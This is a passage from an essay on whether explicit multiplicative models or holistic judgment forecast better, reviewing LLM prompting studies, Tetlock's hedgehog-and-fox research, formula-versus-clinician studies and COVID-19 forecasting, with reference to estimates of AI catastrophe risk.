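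AI Impacts says that successful forecasters chain probabilities together properly and often make explicit calculations when updating on new evidence. The evidence for this is anecdotal, drawn from Tetlock's experience and interviews. Interviews with successful forecasters cannot show whether unsuccessful ones split questions into parts just as often. AI Impacts ranks this practice, called Fermi-izing, 13th in its list of 15 things associated with good forecasting, ordered by importance and by confidence in the evidence. Past accuracy in the same field ranks first, and deliberation, teamwork and the one-hour training all rank above Fermi-izing.

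The project's official forecasts did come from an explicit formula. It averaged volunteers' forecasts, gave more weight to those with better records, and pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%. According to AI Impacts, these forecasts beat a simple average of ordinary forecasters by more than 60%. But such a formula can take purely holistic estimates as inputs. Its success shows the value of combining many people's answers to one question, which is different from one person combining answers to many questions.

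Most of the tournament's questions resolved within a year. Tetlock says that in his earlier research, experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years out, so even a proven benefit in the tournament might not extend to a forecast about 2070.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to forecast either directly or by multiplying the probabilities of stages, and then scored both groups on real events. The closest is the 1988 study by Wright, Saunders and Ayton, which found no benefit from multiplying but had only 36 participants. The Good Judgment Project had enough volunteers and questions to run a much larger test, but it tested its training as a whole.

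A test by niplav used a language model instead of people. Researchers can ask a model the same question under two sets of instructions without the first answer influencing the second, and repeat this hundreds of times at little cost. But the model's answers don't establish how people would perform, because a person told to give only a number can still think first, whereas an ordinary language model does much of its reasoning in the text it writes.

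### GPT-4 and multiplied stages

That difference is a problem for niplav's own experiment. In 2024, he tested GPT-4 on 100 Metaculus questions that had resolved after the model's training. One prompt told it to choose its own stages and use multiplicative decomposition. The other told it to give only a probability. GPT-4 could therefore write out its reasoning only under the first prompt.

Decomposed forecasts scored clearly better than direct ones. niplav scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so a perfect score is 0 and lower numbers are worse. Direct forecasts averaged −0.439 and decomposed ones −0.206. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 64% when forecasting directly and 81% when decomposing. The result surprised niplav, who had put a 75% chance on direct forecasts doing better.

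He still thinks multiplying pushes forecasts too close to zero, but he believes the benefit of thinking more carefully outweighs this. The push toward zero may itself explain part of GPT-4's improvement, though probably not all of it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) note in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that only about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve "yes". On such a set, answering 30% to every question scores better (−0.61) than answering 50% to every question (−0.69), even though neither approach distinguishes between questions.

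A fairer comparison would let the model reason freely in both conditions. niplav suggested telling the model to think step by step without specifying how, and gave a 55% chance that this would beat decomposition.

### A test of 38 prompts

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, came close to that comparison. They gave four models from 2024 a set of 100 questions that resolved in December of that year. The control prompt asked for a probability without forbidding any explanation. Another 37 prompts each made a small change to it, such as asking the model to start from a base rate. The researchers then measured how much each change raised or lowered the Brier score, here on the 0-to-1 scale.

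| Prompt | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Think step by step | −0.011 |
| Start from a base rate | −0.011 |
| Split the question by time | −0.008 |
| Split the question by event | +0.007 |
| Make a Fermi estimate | +0.008 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

Of these six effects, only the harm from Bayesian reasoning was statistically significant. In a simpler analysis, the base-rate prompt also made a significant difference, which fits the tournament data. The step-by-step prompt did slightly better than any of the three kinds of splitting, as niplav had guessed, but the differences are too small to mean much.

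The harm from Bayesian reasoning is a problem for advocates of explicit calculation, since Bayes' rule is the correct way to update a probability. The prompt moved forecasts further from 50%, to an average distance of 20 percentage points, compared with 13 for the control. This hurts accuracy when forecasts are based on little relevant information, as these seem to have been. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, not much better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

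A second study added two models trained to reason at length before answering, and tested longer prompts. Only one of these prompts, written by superforecasters, had a significant effect, and it made forecasts worse by 0.023. It instructed the model to estimate the odds of the event, list two or three other statements that would change those odds if true, estimate the new odds in each case, and then give an overall answer. The prompt did not include a step for estimating how likely the other statements were, so the model could not calculate an overall answer from the conditional odds and had to rely on judgment.

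Schoenegger and colleagues' test could have missed a modest benefit. Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.0055 for each change, so a real improvement of 0.009 would usually not have been statistically significant, even before correcting for the 37 prompts tested.

### Adding researched subquestions

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch tested whether newer models forecast better when a question is also broken into subquestions. In the first version, an AI agent researched each of 500 questions on the web, and Gemini 3 Pro used the research to make a forecast. In the second, another agent also wrote up to five subquestions for each question. GPT-5 researched and forecast these without seeing the original question, and Gemini 3 Pro received the results along with the original research. The Brier score improved from 0.141 in the first version to 0.132 in the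 second.

The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, running from 0.122 to 0.161 without subquestions and from 0.115 to 0.149 with them. This overlap matters less than it seems to because both versions answered the same questions, so a batch of hard questions would raise both scores without changing the gap much. To measure the uncertainty about the gap itself, Bosse and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 500 questions from their set, allowing repeats, and compared the two versions on each sample. The version with subquestions did better in 94.4% of the samples. This is suggestive but falls just short of the usual 95% standard, even on a one-sided test, although the paper's abstract calls the improvement significant.

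Even if the improvement is real, splitting the question may not have caused it. The second version drew on more research, most of which the agents gathered two days later, when more news was available. In a fair control, the agents would have put the same extra effort into researching the original question on the same dates.

The final prompt told Gemini 3 Pro to use the subforecasts if it found them helpful, but not to anchor on them too much. The model therefore made a better-informed holistic judgment instead of multiplying the subforecasts, so the result offers little support for a calculation like Carlsmith's.

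Bosse and colleagues also split the Brier score into two parts. Calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but the measure of how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083. Better information would normally improve separation, so the extra research may not be the main explanation for the better score. Across the full set of questions, the models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%, but only 29% of the events happened, so the subquestions may instead have helped by correcting a bias toward "yes". If so, lowering every forecast by a fixed rule might have worked just as well.

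### Calculating the final forecast

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditForecast, a more recent system that does calculate its answer. It makes a language model build each forecast in stages. The language model first looks for a quantitative model that suits the question and uses it to calculate a starting probability. If the question is whether a share price will cross a threshold, it usually assumes that possible future prices follow a standard probability distribution around today's price, then uses the share's volatility to calculate the chance of a crossing.

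The language model then lists relevant news that the calculation leaves out and gives each item a multiplier. The multiplier is its estimate of how much more likely that evidence would be if the answer were "yes" than if it were "no". AuditForecast converts the starting probability p₀ into odds, multiplies, and converts back:

odds = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

p = odds / (1 + odds)

A starting probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. If two pieces of news have multipliers of 1.5 and 0.8, the odds become 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.3, which is a probability of 23%. Unlike a chain of stages, this calculation can move a forecast in either direction. It assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, so two reports of the same ceasefire should count only once. AuditForecast therefore instructs the language model to merge or drop overlapping items.

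Cao and colleagues compared AuditForecast with agents that search the web, weigh the evidence in prose and then give a probability. They tested three language models on three sources of questions, all resolving in April and May 2026, and AuditForecast had the better overall score in all nine comparisons. With GPT-5.4, its Brier score (lower is better) on the prediction market Polymarket was 0.123, compared with 0.134 for the prose-based agent and 0.149 for market prices. On Kalshi, another prediction market, AuditForecast scored 0.087, the prose-based agent 0.103 and market prices 0.106.

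This is the best evidence so far that an explicit model can improve a language model's forecasts, but much of the improvement seems to come from data. On 369 Polymarket questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the starting probability alone scored 0.098, and the judged multipliers improved this only to 0.094. The system also changed how the agents searched, because they knew which figures to look for once a quantitative model had been chosen.

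To test the effect of the calculation, Cao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 weigh the same kinds of evidence in prose at the last step instead. This version's Brier score was 0.0815, compared with 0.0764 for the full system (lower is better). But the test covered only 37 events. If each counted once, changing a single forecast from 90% to 80% for an event that didn't happen would close almost the whole gap.

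Writing down the multipliers did make mistakes easier to find than they would have been in a prose forecast. Cao and colleagues had another language model compare the multipliers with what later happened to share prices. It rated 73% of them as pointing in the right direction, and found that GPT-5.4 exaggerated the importance of news far more often than it understated it. On one day in April, news of a ceasefire involving Iran drove a broad rise in the market, but only about half of the forecasts for that day included the ceasefire as a factor, even though the agents had often mentioned it in their notes. The judging model was given the outcomes, so hindsight may have influenced these verdicts.

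AuditForecast's first step is the hardest to use for AI catastrophe, because there is no record of catastrophes like the one for share prices. A forecaster could still apply multipliers, but would have to choose the starting estimate by judgment.

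## Hedgehogs, foxes and what their accuracy has to do with models

The best-known evidence on what kind of person forecasts well comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which reports a study he ran for almost twenty years before the Good Judgment Project. He found that experts who drew on many ideas forecast better than experts who relied on one big idea. Either side of the dispute over AI risk could cite this result. A supporter of explicit models might say that splitting a question into parts makes people consider more factors. A critic might reply that a long calculation is still one big idea, expressed in numbers.

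Tetlock turned the distinction between hedgehogs and foxes into something he could measure. He took the labels from Isaiah Berlin's 1953 essay on Tolstoy, which quotes the Greek poet Archilochus: "The fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing." Berlin called Plato a hedgehog and Aristotle a fox, and later said he had meant the exercise as a kind of intellectual game.

### The experts and the questionnaire

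Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, and the three ratings were supposed to add up to 10.

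By 2003 Tetlock had collected 82,361 forecasts. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives about 28,000, probably because it counts each three-part answer once.

Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. As a group, they barely beat a rule of giving each outcome a one-third chance, and they did worse than some simple statistical methods. Education, years of experience, access to classified information and being on the left or the right made no significant difference. In the opening chapter, excerpted in Barnes & Noble's *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, he concludes that what experts think "matters far less than how they think".

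To measure how they thought, he gave them 13 statements to agree or disagree with. Overcoming Bias' *Quiz* reprints them with rescaled weights, giving a total from −54 (hedgehog) to 54 (fox). Where people place themselves on Berlin's scale counts for 7 points. Agreeing with "I dislike questions that can be answered in many different ways" moves a person 6 points toward hedgehog, and being eager to hear other opinions after making up one's mind moves them 5 points toward fox.

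None of the statements is about whether a person builds models or writes down their reasoning. The closest is that we are nearer than many think to finding simple explanations of politics, and agreeing with it counts 5 points toward hedgehog. Both a theorist with an elegant equation and a pundit who attributes everything to oil, without using equations, might agree.

Foxes did better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination. On an overall accuracy measure reported in Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, where higher is better, foxes scored 0.015, random guessing −0.01 and hedgehogs −0.025. The best foxes' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' explained less than 7%.

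According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs predicted change too often and were more willing than foxes to give probabilities of 0% or 100%. They also learned less from their mistakes. Bayes' rule determines how much confidence an expert should lose in a theory when a prediction based on it fails. Hedgehogs lowered their confidence by only 19% of the required amount, and foxes by 59%. When their predictions came true, hedgehogs made 80% of the required change and foxes 60%. Relative to what the rule required, hedgehogs therefore responded about four times as strongly to good news as to bad, while foxes responded about equally to both.

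Both groups tended to forecast as if their own views were certainly correct. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives an event a 90% chance, and she thinks the chance is 30% if the theory is wrong. Her forecast should be (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 78%, but if she ignores the possibility that the theory is wrong, she will say 90%. Collins reports that few of Tetlock's experts allowed for that possibility unprompted. An explicit model can include a term for the chance that it is wrong, but only if its author thinks to add one. Carlsmith did this informally when he added a percentage point or two for routes he had left out.

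### Long-range forecasts in a hedgehog's own field

Foxes forecast better in their own field than outside it, while hedgehogs forecast worse in their own field. LeCompte describes hedgehog experts' long-term forecasts as especially weak, and suggests that these experts become less accurate the further ahead they project a rigid view, and less flexible the more they know. Hedgehogs with extreme political views did far worse than moderate ones, while extremism made little difference among foxes.

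A specialist who uses a single theory to forecast the effects of AI in 2100 is much like Tetlock's hedgehogs, whether the theory implies that catastrophe is nearly certain or nearly impossible. But Tetlock's questions covered only the next few years, so his results give us reason to distrust such a forecast without showing how wrong it is likely to be.

Tschoegl and Armstrong note that Tetlock's hedgehogs occasionally got things very right. This counts in hedgehogs' favor more for AI than for most subjects, because someone who usually expects the world to stay the same will miss rare, drastic changes, and an AI catastrophe would be one.

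Tetlock tested this defense by giving extra credit for bold forecasts that came true, but no reasonable amount made up for the ones that failed. Partial credit for near misses closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes only when the adjustments were implausibly large. Some hedgehogs argued that the study was too short to vindicate their views of long-run trends, but they disagreed so much about those trends that only a few could have been right.

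Correctly predicting a big change is weak evidence of skill. Suppose a country has a 5% chance of a coup each year. A hedgehog who says 60% every year will eventually be able to claim that she predicted a coup, but her average Brier score (lower is better) will be about 0.35. A fox who says 5% every year will score about 0.05. The fox will never seem to have predicted a coup, but a government that considers a coup disastrous can prepare for one based on a 5% chance.

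Hedgehogs are more useful in groups. Their average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes' average and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors partly canceled out. Tschoegl, who spent six years forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank in Tokyo, suggests consulting four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic one, then averaging the six forecasts and using their spread to gauge the risk. Averaging works best when the hedgehogs err in different directions. If AI researchers all rely on the same flawed argument, averaging their estimates won't remove the resulting error.

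### Later tests of the scale and of open-mindedness

The fox's advantage was much smaller in the Good Judgment Project. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 volunteers who forecast up to 199 events over two years. The volunteers rated themselves on a five-point scale from fox to hedgehog. The researchers also measured need for closure (a wish to reach conclusions quickly and avoid ambiguity) and actively open-minded thinking (a willingness to weigh evidence against one's own beliefs).

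The table shows how some of their measures correlated with the Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty. Lower scores are better, so a negative correlation means that people with more of the trait were more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| More hedgehog-like | 0.09 |
| Need for closure | 0.03 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
| Pattern-recognition test | −0.23 |
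| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Forecasts made per question | −0.49 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for. Being foxlike accounted for less than 1% of the differences in accuracy, open-minded thinking for about 1%, and updating forecasts often for 24%. Mellers and colleagues describe open-minded thinking as the only one of the first three measures that significantly predicted accuracy, but with over 700 people a correlation of 0.09 would normally also be significant at the usual 5% level. Open-mindedness added nothing significant in a regression that included intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork, but it had a small effect in a more elaborate statistical model.

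These results don't refute Tetlock's earlier finding. One self-rating is a cruder measure than responses to 13 statements, and people who volunteer for a forecasting tournament are probably more alike than the experts he recruited. The paper also lists self-rating scores from 1.9 to 6, which a single five-point question could not produce. Still, the later study gives little reason to judge an individual forecaster by whether she calls herself a fox.

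Updating may not improve forecasts of AI extinction either. Its benefit disappeared when Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, as one would expect if people gained by replacing stale forecasts with better-informed ones. Forecasters need informative news to do that, and there is little such news about whether people could control superintelligent AI.

Experiments by Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, suggest that open-minded people also become more accurate mainly by gathering more information. In the first experiment, 183 people could look at pictures of scattered objects as many times as they liked, for four seconds each time. They then judged which type of object was the most common and gave a range for the total number. Open-minded thinking explained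 about 3% of the variation in accuracy on the question about type and 8% on the question about number, largely because open-minded people looked more times.

In the second experiment, Haran and colleagues fixed the number of viewings at two, five or eight, and open-minded people did no better than others. But the participants had no prior opinion about the pictures, so the experiment could not test whether open-minded people are better at abandoning a mistaken belief.

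In the third study, 200 people predicted the results of ten past American football games and could request up to ten facts about each. Open-minded people requested more facts. They did better on the six games won by the team with the better record, where open-mindedness explained about 4% of the variation in accuracy, but not on the four upsets. People who requested more facts did worse on the upsets because most of the facts favored the wrong team. Nobody can tell beforehand which games will be upsets, so the gain on the other six overstates how much open-mindedness helps in practice. An AI catastrophe might resemble an upset if the historical record is misleading.

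### Counting ideas and writing them down

Whether someone combines many ideas is a separate question from whether they write their reasoning as a model. All four combinations exist:

| | Written as a model | Not written as a model |
|---|---|---|
| One idea | A single statistical model that extrapolates past trends, like those Tetlock compared with his experts | Supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq who still insisted a year later that weapons of mass destruction would turn up |
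| Many ideas | Superforecasters who compare several rough calculations and base rates | Tetlock's foxes, who weighed conflicting considerations informally |

The foxes and hedgehogs in Tetlock's study all gave numerical probabilities. Collins thinks the experts are unlikely to have built a model for every question and probably answered many off the top of their heads. The study therefore mostly compared one kind of holistic estimate with another. It is not evidence that foxes should avoid models or that building one would make hedgehogs more accurate.

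The best statistical models in Tetlock's study were more accurate than even the foxes, although each applied a single method, so relying on one idea is not necessarily a flaw. Those models had past data to work from, which a model of human extinction lacks.

Someone who accepted Carlsmith's 5% and ignored all other evidence would belong in the top left of the table. The six factors in his estimate would not make that person a fox, because all six describe one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith behaved more like a fox, since he allowed for other routes and later revised his estimate. A holistic estimate of 10% could come from a hedgehog or a fox. Cluster thinking is a fox's method, and it can include any number of calculations.

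### How elaborating scenarios inflated probabilities

Foxes had one serious weakness that matters to anyone who splits a forecast into detailed branches. Consultants often recommend imagining a wide range of futures to counter overconfidence. Tetlock had his experts try this for the possible breakup of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. For Canada, they gave probabilities to detailed combinations of events, including separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony.

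Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterward, the probabilities of the detailed branches added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes. Foxes who specialized in the subject were the worst affected, according to Econlib (2006). Each story seemed plausible while they were considering it, and they lost sight of the alternatives. Hedgehogs dismissed the stories that didn't fit their theories, which protected them here. LeCompte adds that the inflation grew with the amount of detail and was greater for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same.

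The distortion remains even after forecasters rescale their probabilities to total 100%. Suppose a fox starts with a 30% chance that Canada breaks up and a 70% chance that it doesn't. After the exercise, her branches for a breakup add up to 120% and the others to 89%, for a total of 209%. Dividing everything by 2.09 gives a 57% chance of a breakup, almost twice her original estimate. Tetlock's foxes became less accurate after adjusting, falling to the hedgehogs' level.

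The inconsistency is a mistake whether or not Canada broke up. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence, because it comes from only two subjects and the exercise raised the probabilities of events that did not happen. If Canada had broken up, the same increase would have made the forecasts more accurate.

Tetlock's experts estimated the probabilities of alternative ways for something to happen, which are added together. Someone who lists ten ways AI could cause human extinction and gives each a 2% chance gets a total of 20% if no two can happen together, perhaps without believing that extinction was that likely. Carlsmith multiplies probabilities instead of adding them, so the exercise does not show that his estimate is too high. It is more relevant to the percentage point or two he adds for omitted routes, which might grow if he tried to replace it with a detailed list of them.

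Writing out the branches did at least make the error visible, since a total of 209% is obviously wrong. If a fox had imagined the same stories and then given a single probability, nobody could have told from it that the stories had swayed her. Elaborating scenarios also does not necessarily make forecasts worse. In the Good Judgment Project's first year, Chang and colleagues found that people who had taken a scenario course made better forecasts, though the course taught them to avoid overconfidence as well as to use decision trees.

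## When formulas beat experts and when experts can be trusted

The statistical models that beat Tetlock's foxes are one example in a much longer record of formulas outperforming experts. Psychologists have compared the two since the 1950s, mostly in medicine, mental health and education. Whether this research supports trusting an explicit model of AI risk over a hunch depends on why the formulas won.

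### Clinical and statistical prediction

In clinical prediction, a person judges a case by thinking over the facts and perhaps discussing them with colleagues. In statistical or mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the facts into a prediction. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish the two by how they combine data. A statistical prediction can therefore include a doctor's impression of how ill a patient looks, as long as the equation determines how much weight the impression gets.

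In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published an influential review of about 20 studies that compared simple formulas with people, mostly clinical psychologists, at predicting outcomes such as academic success or violence. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how well they would do in combat. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate.

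*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about human health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas did better in 63 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, also found only a modest advantage for formulas. Grove and colleagues excluded nonhuman outcomes such as horse races and the weather, so their result is at best indirect evidence about forecasting a technology.

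One reason formulas do well is that people are inconsistent, often judging the same case differently on different days. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted an equation to each clinician's judgments, then used it on new cases. Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that 26 of the 29 equations were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each equation was based only on that clinician's judgments, but it always gave the same answer for the same test results.

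### Why equal weights often suffice

Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, wanted to know how much the weights in a formula matter, so he and Bernard Corrigan compared judges with several kinds of equation. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcomes, where 1 would be perfect. The random weights were random only in size, so a better test score, for example, always counted in a student's favor.

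| Prediction | Judges | Equation imitating judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

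Equal weights predicted better than the judges in all four rows and better than the fitted weights in three. The judges' figure in the last row is uncertain because Dawes could compare the admissions committee's ratings with later outcomes for only 23 of the 111 students.

Suppose a university has to choose between one applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would make the grades almost irrelevant, so the university first has to standardize them:

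standardized score = (score − average) / standard deviation.

If applicants average 650 on the test with a standard deviation of 75, and 3.5 in grades with a standard deviation of 0.25, the totals are:

First applicant: (750 − 650)/75 + (3.3 − 3.5)/0.25 = 1.33 − 0.80 = 0.53

Second applicant: (680 − 650)/75 + (3.7 − 3.5)/0.25 = 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20

Equal weights favor the second applicant, but counting the test twice would favor the first, by 1.87 to 1.60, so the choice of weights can decide a close case. The choice matters much less across all applicants. If test scores and grades are uncorrelated, the two formulas' totals have a correlation of about 0.95.

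Fitted weights can do worse than equal weights when the sample is too small to estimate them reliably. Dawes says that fitted weights need about 15 or 20 cases for each item in the equation to do better than equal ones. They did better in the psychosis study, which had 861 patients and 11 test scales, or about 78 cases per scale. They did worse in the Illinois study, which had 90 students and 10 items, or 9 cases per item.

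Experts still have to choose the variables and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each biopsy and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but an equation using the features they had recorded did.

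Even one well-chosen measure can predict better than experts. When 43 loan officers judged which of 60 companies would go bankrupt within three years, they were right 74% of the time on average. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right 80% of the time. Dawes seems to have singled out this ratio after the results were in, so part of its lead may be luck.

### Tetlock's statistical benchmarks

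Tetlock made a similar comparison in politics and economics. His simplest rules assumed that outcomes would occur as often as they had in the past, or that a country's recent trend would continue. The more elaborate statistical models projected future figures from earlier ones. For example, if a government's share of spending had risen for three years, a trend rule would predict another rise, while an expert might expect a new finance minister to reverse the trend. The expert would sometimes be right, but Tetlock's results suggest that experts made too many such exceptions.

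Kahneman and Klein conclude from the experts' poor record that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible", because history depends on too many accidents, such as the sex of the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao. That conclusion is too strong for the few years that Tetlock's questions covered. If those outcomes had been completely unpredictable, his statistical models could not have reliably beaten chance either. The models must have picked up some regularities that the experts missed or failed to apply consistently.

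### Formulas without outcomes

Carlsmith's calculation combines judgments mechanically, and Dawes offers some support for doing this without data on outcomes. For example, a graduate school might want to admit people who will flourish in their profession, but it cannot measure that until decades later. It can still add up test scores, grades and letters of recommendation if it has good reason to think each is a favorable sign.

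Dawes describes how such a formula was used to choose a bullet for the Denver police in the 1970s. The police wanted one more likely to stop an attacker, while opponents feared worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what mattered to them, had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those points, and gave the points equal weight. The experts rated the winning bullet more likely to stop an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury than the one the police were using, and the city council accepted it.

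These formulas rank options, whereas Carlsmith estimates the probability of a single event. The correlations in Dawes's table would stay the same if somebody doubled every prediction, so they don't measure whether the predictions were too high or too low overall. Dawes defends this measure by arguing that most social decisions are choices between alternatives. His method could help a regulator rank ten AI systems by adding standardized scores for dangerous abilities, internet access and weak monitoring, provided each of these increases the risk. But the ranking would not show whether the riskiest system had a 0.01% or a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

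Much of formulas' advantage also comes from treating many cases alike, and human extinction from AI is only one case. Nobody has checked Carlsmith's six judgments, or their product, against outcomes. His calculation may still be better than an unaided guess, but research on formulas that were fitted to past outcomes or tested on them doesn't show that it is.

### Forecasting COVID-19

The early pandemic provides a closer comparison, because conditions kept changing and people had to forecast in real time. For *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues collected weekly forecasts of reported cases and deaths from October 2020 to March 2021. The forecasts came from 32 people, about half of whom called themselves experts. The researchers averaged these into a crowd forecast and compared it with two models of their own and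 an ensemble of about five models from other teams.

Their renewal model estimated how many people each infected person was infecting and assumed this number would stay constant. Their other model, the convolution model, predicted deaths from the number of reported cases, the share of patients who die and the usual delay before death. The scoring rule penalizes forecast ranges for being wide and for missing the outcome. The table gives scores for forecasts made two weeks ahead, relative to the ensemble's scores. Lower scores are better.

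| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Ensemble of other teams' models | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | not used | 1.22 |

The crowd beat the ensemble on cases by 11% but was 26% worse on deaths. In Germany, every method missed the November peak in cases, but the crowd adjusted fastest afterward. Bosse and colleagues suggest that the crowd's members knew about a partial lockdown and new testing rules, which would have been hard to build into a model. Deaths depend more directly on past cases, so calculating the delay helps more there and intuition helps less.

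The crowd was also overconfident. Its 90% ranges for cases contained the true number only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% of the time four weeks ahead. The renewal model's central forecasts were less accurate, but its ranges widened more realistically with time.

This was a small study. A typical forecast combined only six people's answers, and most participants dropped out after one week. The only two who forecast every week were among the paper's authors. Averaging usually improves forecasts, so comparing a crowd with a single model is also unfair to the model. But the ensemble had the same advantage as the crowd.

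The team ran a larger test in the UK in the summer of 2021. LSHTM, a public health school in London, reports that 93 people took part over 13 weeks. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) found that the crowd did about as well as an ensemble of models on cases and deaths, although the result depended on how the forecasts were scored. The official ensemble included the crowd's forecasts, which probably made their performance look more similar than it was.

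The British study also tested a mix of judgment and modeling. Some participants forecast how many people each infected person would infect, and a computer simulation calculated the resulting cases and deaths. These forecasts were about as good as direct forecasts for cases but worse for deaths. Participants could use either method, so the comparison was not randomized, but it shows that putting human judgment into a well-understood equation doesn't necessarily improve the answer.

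Earlier research gives little reason to think judgment has a special advantage on new problems. According to Bosse and colleagues, people beat computer models at forecasting two American flu seasons but did worse on the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya, a disease previously almost unknown in the Americas. The human forecasters in these studies could also consult models, so the results do not cleanly separate judgment from calculation. The COVID-19 crowd's advantage on cases probably came from relevant news that the models left out.

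### Fire commanders and nurses

Klein spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition works. In the 1980s, he and two colleagues interviewed commanders of firefighting companies, who have to act too quickly to list and compare their options. The commanders usually thought of only one plan, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. That plan came to mind because the fire resembled others they had seen or imagined over more than a decade. They pictured how it would play out, adjusted it if they saw a problem, and moved on to another only if they could not fix it. Experience also helped them notice signs that a building was about to collapse.

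The evidence for the fire commanders' skill is weaker than Meehl's evidence against clinicians. Researchers in Klein's field usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and their history of success, and rarely compare them with the best possible formula. A commander could be much better than a novice and still worse than a formula, if one could be built for house fires.

Research on nurses in neonatal intensive care provides a clearer check. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter asked them to describe particular incidents in detail and identified the signs the nurses were using. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later project confirmed the findings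 at another hospital and turned them into a training program. The nurses' knowledge was tacit in Polanyi's sense, but other people could recover much of it and write it down.

### When intuition earns trust

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they began working together, because Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, but they came to agree on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues about what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Both conditions follow from Herbert Simon's view, which they adopt, that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. The nurses met both conditions. A stock trader gets plenty of feedback, but the market doesn't meet the first condition, because any public information that reliably predicted a stock's price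 would already have changed it.

Feedback can also mislead. An early 20th-century physician often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and he was usually right. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself.

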